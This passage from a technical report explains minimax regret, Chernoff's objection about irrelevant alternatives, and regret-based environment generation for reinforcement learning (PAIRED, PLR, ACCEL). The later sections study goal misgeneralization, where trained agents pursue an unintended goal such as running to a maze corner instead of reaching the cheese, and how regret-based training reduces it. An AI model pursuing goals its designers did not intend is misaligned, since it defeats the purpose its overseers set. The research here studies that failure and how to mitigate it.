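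As Manski (2025) notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, maximin and minimax regret coincide when the best achievable result is the same in every environment. With the blind levers, for example, both recommend a fair coin. The rules differ when no policy can do well in some environment. Adding an environment in which both levers lose made every policy equally good under maximin, but the regret there is 0 whatever the agent does, so minimax regret still recommends the coin. The finch managers' pessimistic fifth expert also has less influence under minimax regret, because intervening wastes at most 5 points a year if that expert is right, while doing nothing could forgo up to 15 if another expert is right.

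Savage also complained that maximin can make evidence useless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, for a family of treatment choices, a maximin planner keeps the existing treatment regardless of the data.

### An option that nobody chooses

Now add a third option, R, which pays −2 in A and 12 in B.

| Option | Pays in A | Pays in B | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
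|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| R | −2 | 12 | Not available | 12 |

Adding R raises the best result in B from 2 to 12, which adds 10 points to the regret of both P and Q there. The agent switches from P to Q, even though it doesn't choose R. Maximin picks Q with or without R, because an option's lowest result doesn't depend on what else is available.

Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option the agent doesn't choose should not change its choice among the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one environment can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a new option with suitable payoffs. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore steer the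 decision by adding a decoy. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) adds that no single ranking of options can represent such choices, whereas a ranking can always represent maximin choices.

Defenders of regret can reply that R is relevant because it makes 12 points achievable in B, so an agent that takes P there now misses 11 points instead of 1. Manski values the rule because a policy with a small maximum regret scores close to the best achievable in every environment, and how close depends on what is achievable. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of independence as the behavioural sign that a person is facing ambiguity.

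A weaker principle still holds. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses an axiom under which adding new options does not change the choice among the old ones, as long as no new option is strictly the best in any environment. If R scored only 2 in B, adding it would not change the regret of any other option.

The switch to Q also happens only if the planner cannot randomise. Choosing between P and R with a fair coin pays 4 on average in A and 6.5 in B, which beats Q in both. The mixture with the smallest maximum regret picks P with probability 12/23 and R otherwise, and its regret is 5.7 in both environments. Manski studies a planner who treats many people and can split them between treatments, which has the same effect as randomising. Without R, such a planner would give P to eight-ninths of the people and Q to the rest.

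### A generator that looks for regret

In reinforcement learning, the options are policies and the environments are the settings of a simulator, called levels. A 13 × 13 grid has more than 10⁵⁰ possible wall layouts, so programs can't compute the regret in all of them. They have to train on a sample instead, and they use the decision rule to choose it.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed that developers supply a simulator with free parameters and leave a program to pick the levels for training. They call this unsupervised environment design and match three ways of picking levels to three decision rules:

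| Levels chosen | Decision rule | Difficulty in mazes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Equal weight on every level | Long corridors almost never appear |
| For the learner's lowest reward | Maximin | The goal ends up walled off |
| For the learner's highest regret | Minimax regret | Someone has to estimate the best possible result |

Their own method, PAIRED, estimates the best possible result with a second learner:

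1. A generator network places a start, a goal and up to 50 blocks on the grid.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the developers want to train, and a second agent, the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Training pushes the generator to raise this number and the protagonist to outscore the antagonist, and vice versa.

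If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0 and the generator gets a reward of 0. An agent that reaches the goal in M of the T allowed steps scores 1 − 0.9·M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the generator gets 0.964 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps and the protagonist fails to solve, and 0.64 if the antagonist takes 100 steps. The generator therefore does best with the easiest mazes that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist has learned those, only harder mazes produce regret.

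Dennis and colleagues link this contest to minimax regret by treating the generator and the antagonist as one player whose payoff is the regret. The protagonist's payoff is the negative of the regret, so the minimax theorem applies, as it did in the card game. If neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the protagonist's largest regret is as small as possible.

The blind levers example shows why the generator and the antagonist have to coordinate. Suppose both agents always pull lever a and the generator tosses a coin to pick the environment. The estimated regret is 0, and none of the three can change it alone. If the antagonist switches to lever b, it still wins half the time, and if the generator always picks environment 2, both agents lose. Yet the protagonist's true regret in environment 2 is 1. The estimate would reveal this only if the generator switched to environment 2 and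 the antagonist switched to lever b together. In experiments, two variants of PAIRED that broke this coordination performed worse than the original.

Dennis and colleagues also prove a result about tasks where the gap between success and failure scores is wider than the spread of scores within either group. If one policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, then minimax regret selects a policy that does so. Suppose a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in each of five levels, and five others each score 0 in a different level and 100 in the remaining four. With the levels weighted equally, the others have a higher average, at 80, but their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the reliable policy.

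The experiments tested trained agents on mazes designed by people. The agents could see only a small area around them. PAIRED agents solved the two hardest mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of 50 trials. Agents trained against a reward-minimising generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

The results depended on how the generator built mazes. When it instead filled in the grid square by square, the agents learned to solve mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this type builds mostly unsolvable mazes, which give it no regret to learn from. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED competitive with methods that replay stored levels, partly by rewarding the generator and both agents for more varied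 behaviour.

### Estimating the best possible result

The replay methods need no antagonist. They store levels and compare the agent's current score in each with an estimate of the best achievable score, often the highest score the agent has ever reached in that level. This fails when the agent has never solved a maze, because both scores are then 0. The program can't distinguish a hard maze from an impossible one, so it discards both.

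Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, and offer a new estimate that outperforms them in their tests. Others have stopped using regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, selects levels by "learnability", which favours levels the agent solves some of the time. This can make training efficient, but the minimax regret theorem no longer applies.

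### Cheese in the corner

A mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. The program rewards it only for reaching the cheese, but a mouse that has learned to run to the corner does almost as well. If the cheese later turns up elsewhere, that mouse will run skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a goal that its designers did not intend. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether regret-based training prevents it, using three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid:

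| Task | Rewarded goal | Goal that usually coincides with it | Levels that separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | The cheese is elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish are apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

Let α be the share of separating levels in training. The paper's first theorem concerns training that maximizes the average score on a fixed distribution of levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.01, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores at most 0.01 below the optimum on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse, even if the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. How likely it is depends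 on what the network learns most easily.

The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best average score on every distribution of levels, including any the agent meets after training. This holds because the mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and so at most ε on average, however often each maze occurs. Conversely, only such policies are within ε of the best average score on every distribution.

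This is the easy case from the start of the report, in which the policy can observe the true environment. The only problem is finding the right policy through training.

### Random levels against chosen ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomization** draws fresh levels at random from a fixed distribution.
- **Robust prioritized level replay (PLR)** also draws random levels, but stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those.
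- **ACCEL** does the same and adds edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, an edit could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

They ran PLR and ACCEL with two estimates of the best possible score: the highest score recorded for the level, and the exact answer from an algorithm that solves the maze, which would rarely be available in practice. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests, with α between 0.00001 and 0.1. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the separating generator.

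Domain randomization needed an α of about 10% to produce the intended behaviour in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Below these values, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but went for the wrong goal on separating ones. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower values. ACCEL with exact scores was robust in all three tasks at every positive α tested, down to one separating level in 100,000.

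The program amplified rare levels. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program keeps such a level in the store once it finds one, and ACCEL fills the store with variants of it. The training settings imply that ACCEL drew about 1.6 million random mazes per run, so only about 16 of them would have been separating mazes at the lowest α.

Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the agent has to play extra levels to score them, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. In the dish task, domain randomization with 1.5 billion steps gradually caught up at an α of 0.1%, but at lower values of α it stayed behind what most regret methods had achieved in 200 million steps.

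A generator that minimises reward did far worse. About 80% of the levels in its store were mazes with no path to the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary random levels. Agents trained on its levels failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Where the regret methods failed

The clearest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the highest score on record. An agent seldom gets a high score by luck when there are only three chests, so the record stays low and ACCEL underestimates the regret of the levels that matter. Copying levels then made this worse, because ACCEL copied the wrong ones.

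Every method except ACCEL with exact scores also had an α below which it stopped working. With no separating levels, even that version failed unless its edits could create them. ACCEL succeeded with an α of 0 when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that put the cheese anywhere, which in effect gave it another source of separating levels.

The researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found agents that reached it in most positions but consistently failed to reach it in a few.

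The dish result depends on the network's input, which included six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's to make the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at low values of α. The advantage of regret training is therefore largest where the network is biased toward the wrong goal.

All the methods also need a correct reward in the separating levels. If the designers never thought about cheese outside the corner and the program rewarded the wrong thing there, the agent would learn the wrong goal faster as the methods found more of those levels.

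### Mazes that look alike

The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see which level it is in. In the blind lever example, the smallest possible maximum regret is 1/2. If the agent meets only environment 1, choosing a lever by coin flip scores 1/2 on average, while pulling lever a would score 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the possible shortfall grows by a gap like the one here, between the smallest possible maximum regret and the regret that is unavoidable on the levels the agent actually meets.

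Training can also stall. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and reaching the other end gives −1. Choosing an end at random therefore averages 0, a regret of 1, and no policy can have a lower regret in both mazes. The simulator also contains ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, where regret never exceeds 0.9. A perfect generator would show the agent only the two T-mazes, so the agent could satisfy minimax regret while remaining hopeless at ordinary mazes.

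They suggest solving the problem in stages. Their program first finds a minimax regret policy and fixes its behaviour for every history that can arise in the highest-regret levels. Subject to that constraint, it then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeats until it has covered them all. The policy keeps its original regret guarantee, and the largest regret in the remaining levels cannot rise. The program is a proof of concept, since covering every level is infeasible in a large simulator.

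### A guarantee that rests on samples

The robust planners in earlier sections could stop early and still report a valid guarantee because they computed a policy's result in every model on the list. A training program doesn't compute these results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a conditional guarantee instead. If the generator always finds levels whose regret is within η of the true maximum, the policy is within ε + η of the best on any distribution. But nobody measures η, and it may be close to 1 even when the training curves look fine, because a solvable maze that the agent has never solved can have an estimated regret of 0 and a true regret near 1.

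Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium that the theorems describe. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still states the minimax regret result only for a learning process that reaches it. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the program chooses levels based on the agent's behaviour, which changes as the agent learns from those levels. An estimate from an earlier round therefore describes a policy that the agent no longer follows.

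Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as systems become more capable, because a better generator should find rare, revealing levels more easily. That is plausible, but their experiments used small grids and did not test it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. These tests give evidence about typical behaviour but do not bound the worst case.

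Testing the finished agent has the same limit. If the agent solves all 256 randomly drawn, solvable mazes, its failure rate on that distribution is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but it may still fail every time in a maze that the test generator draws once in a million.
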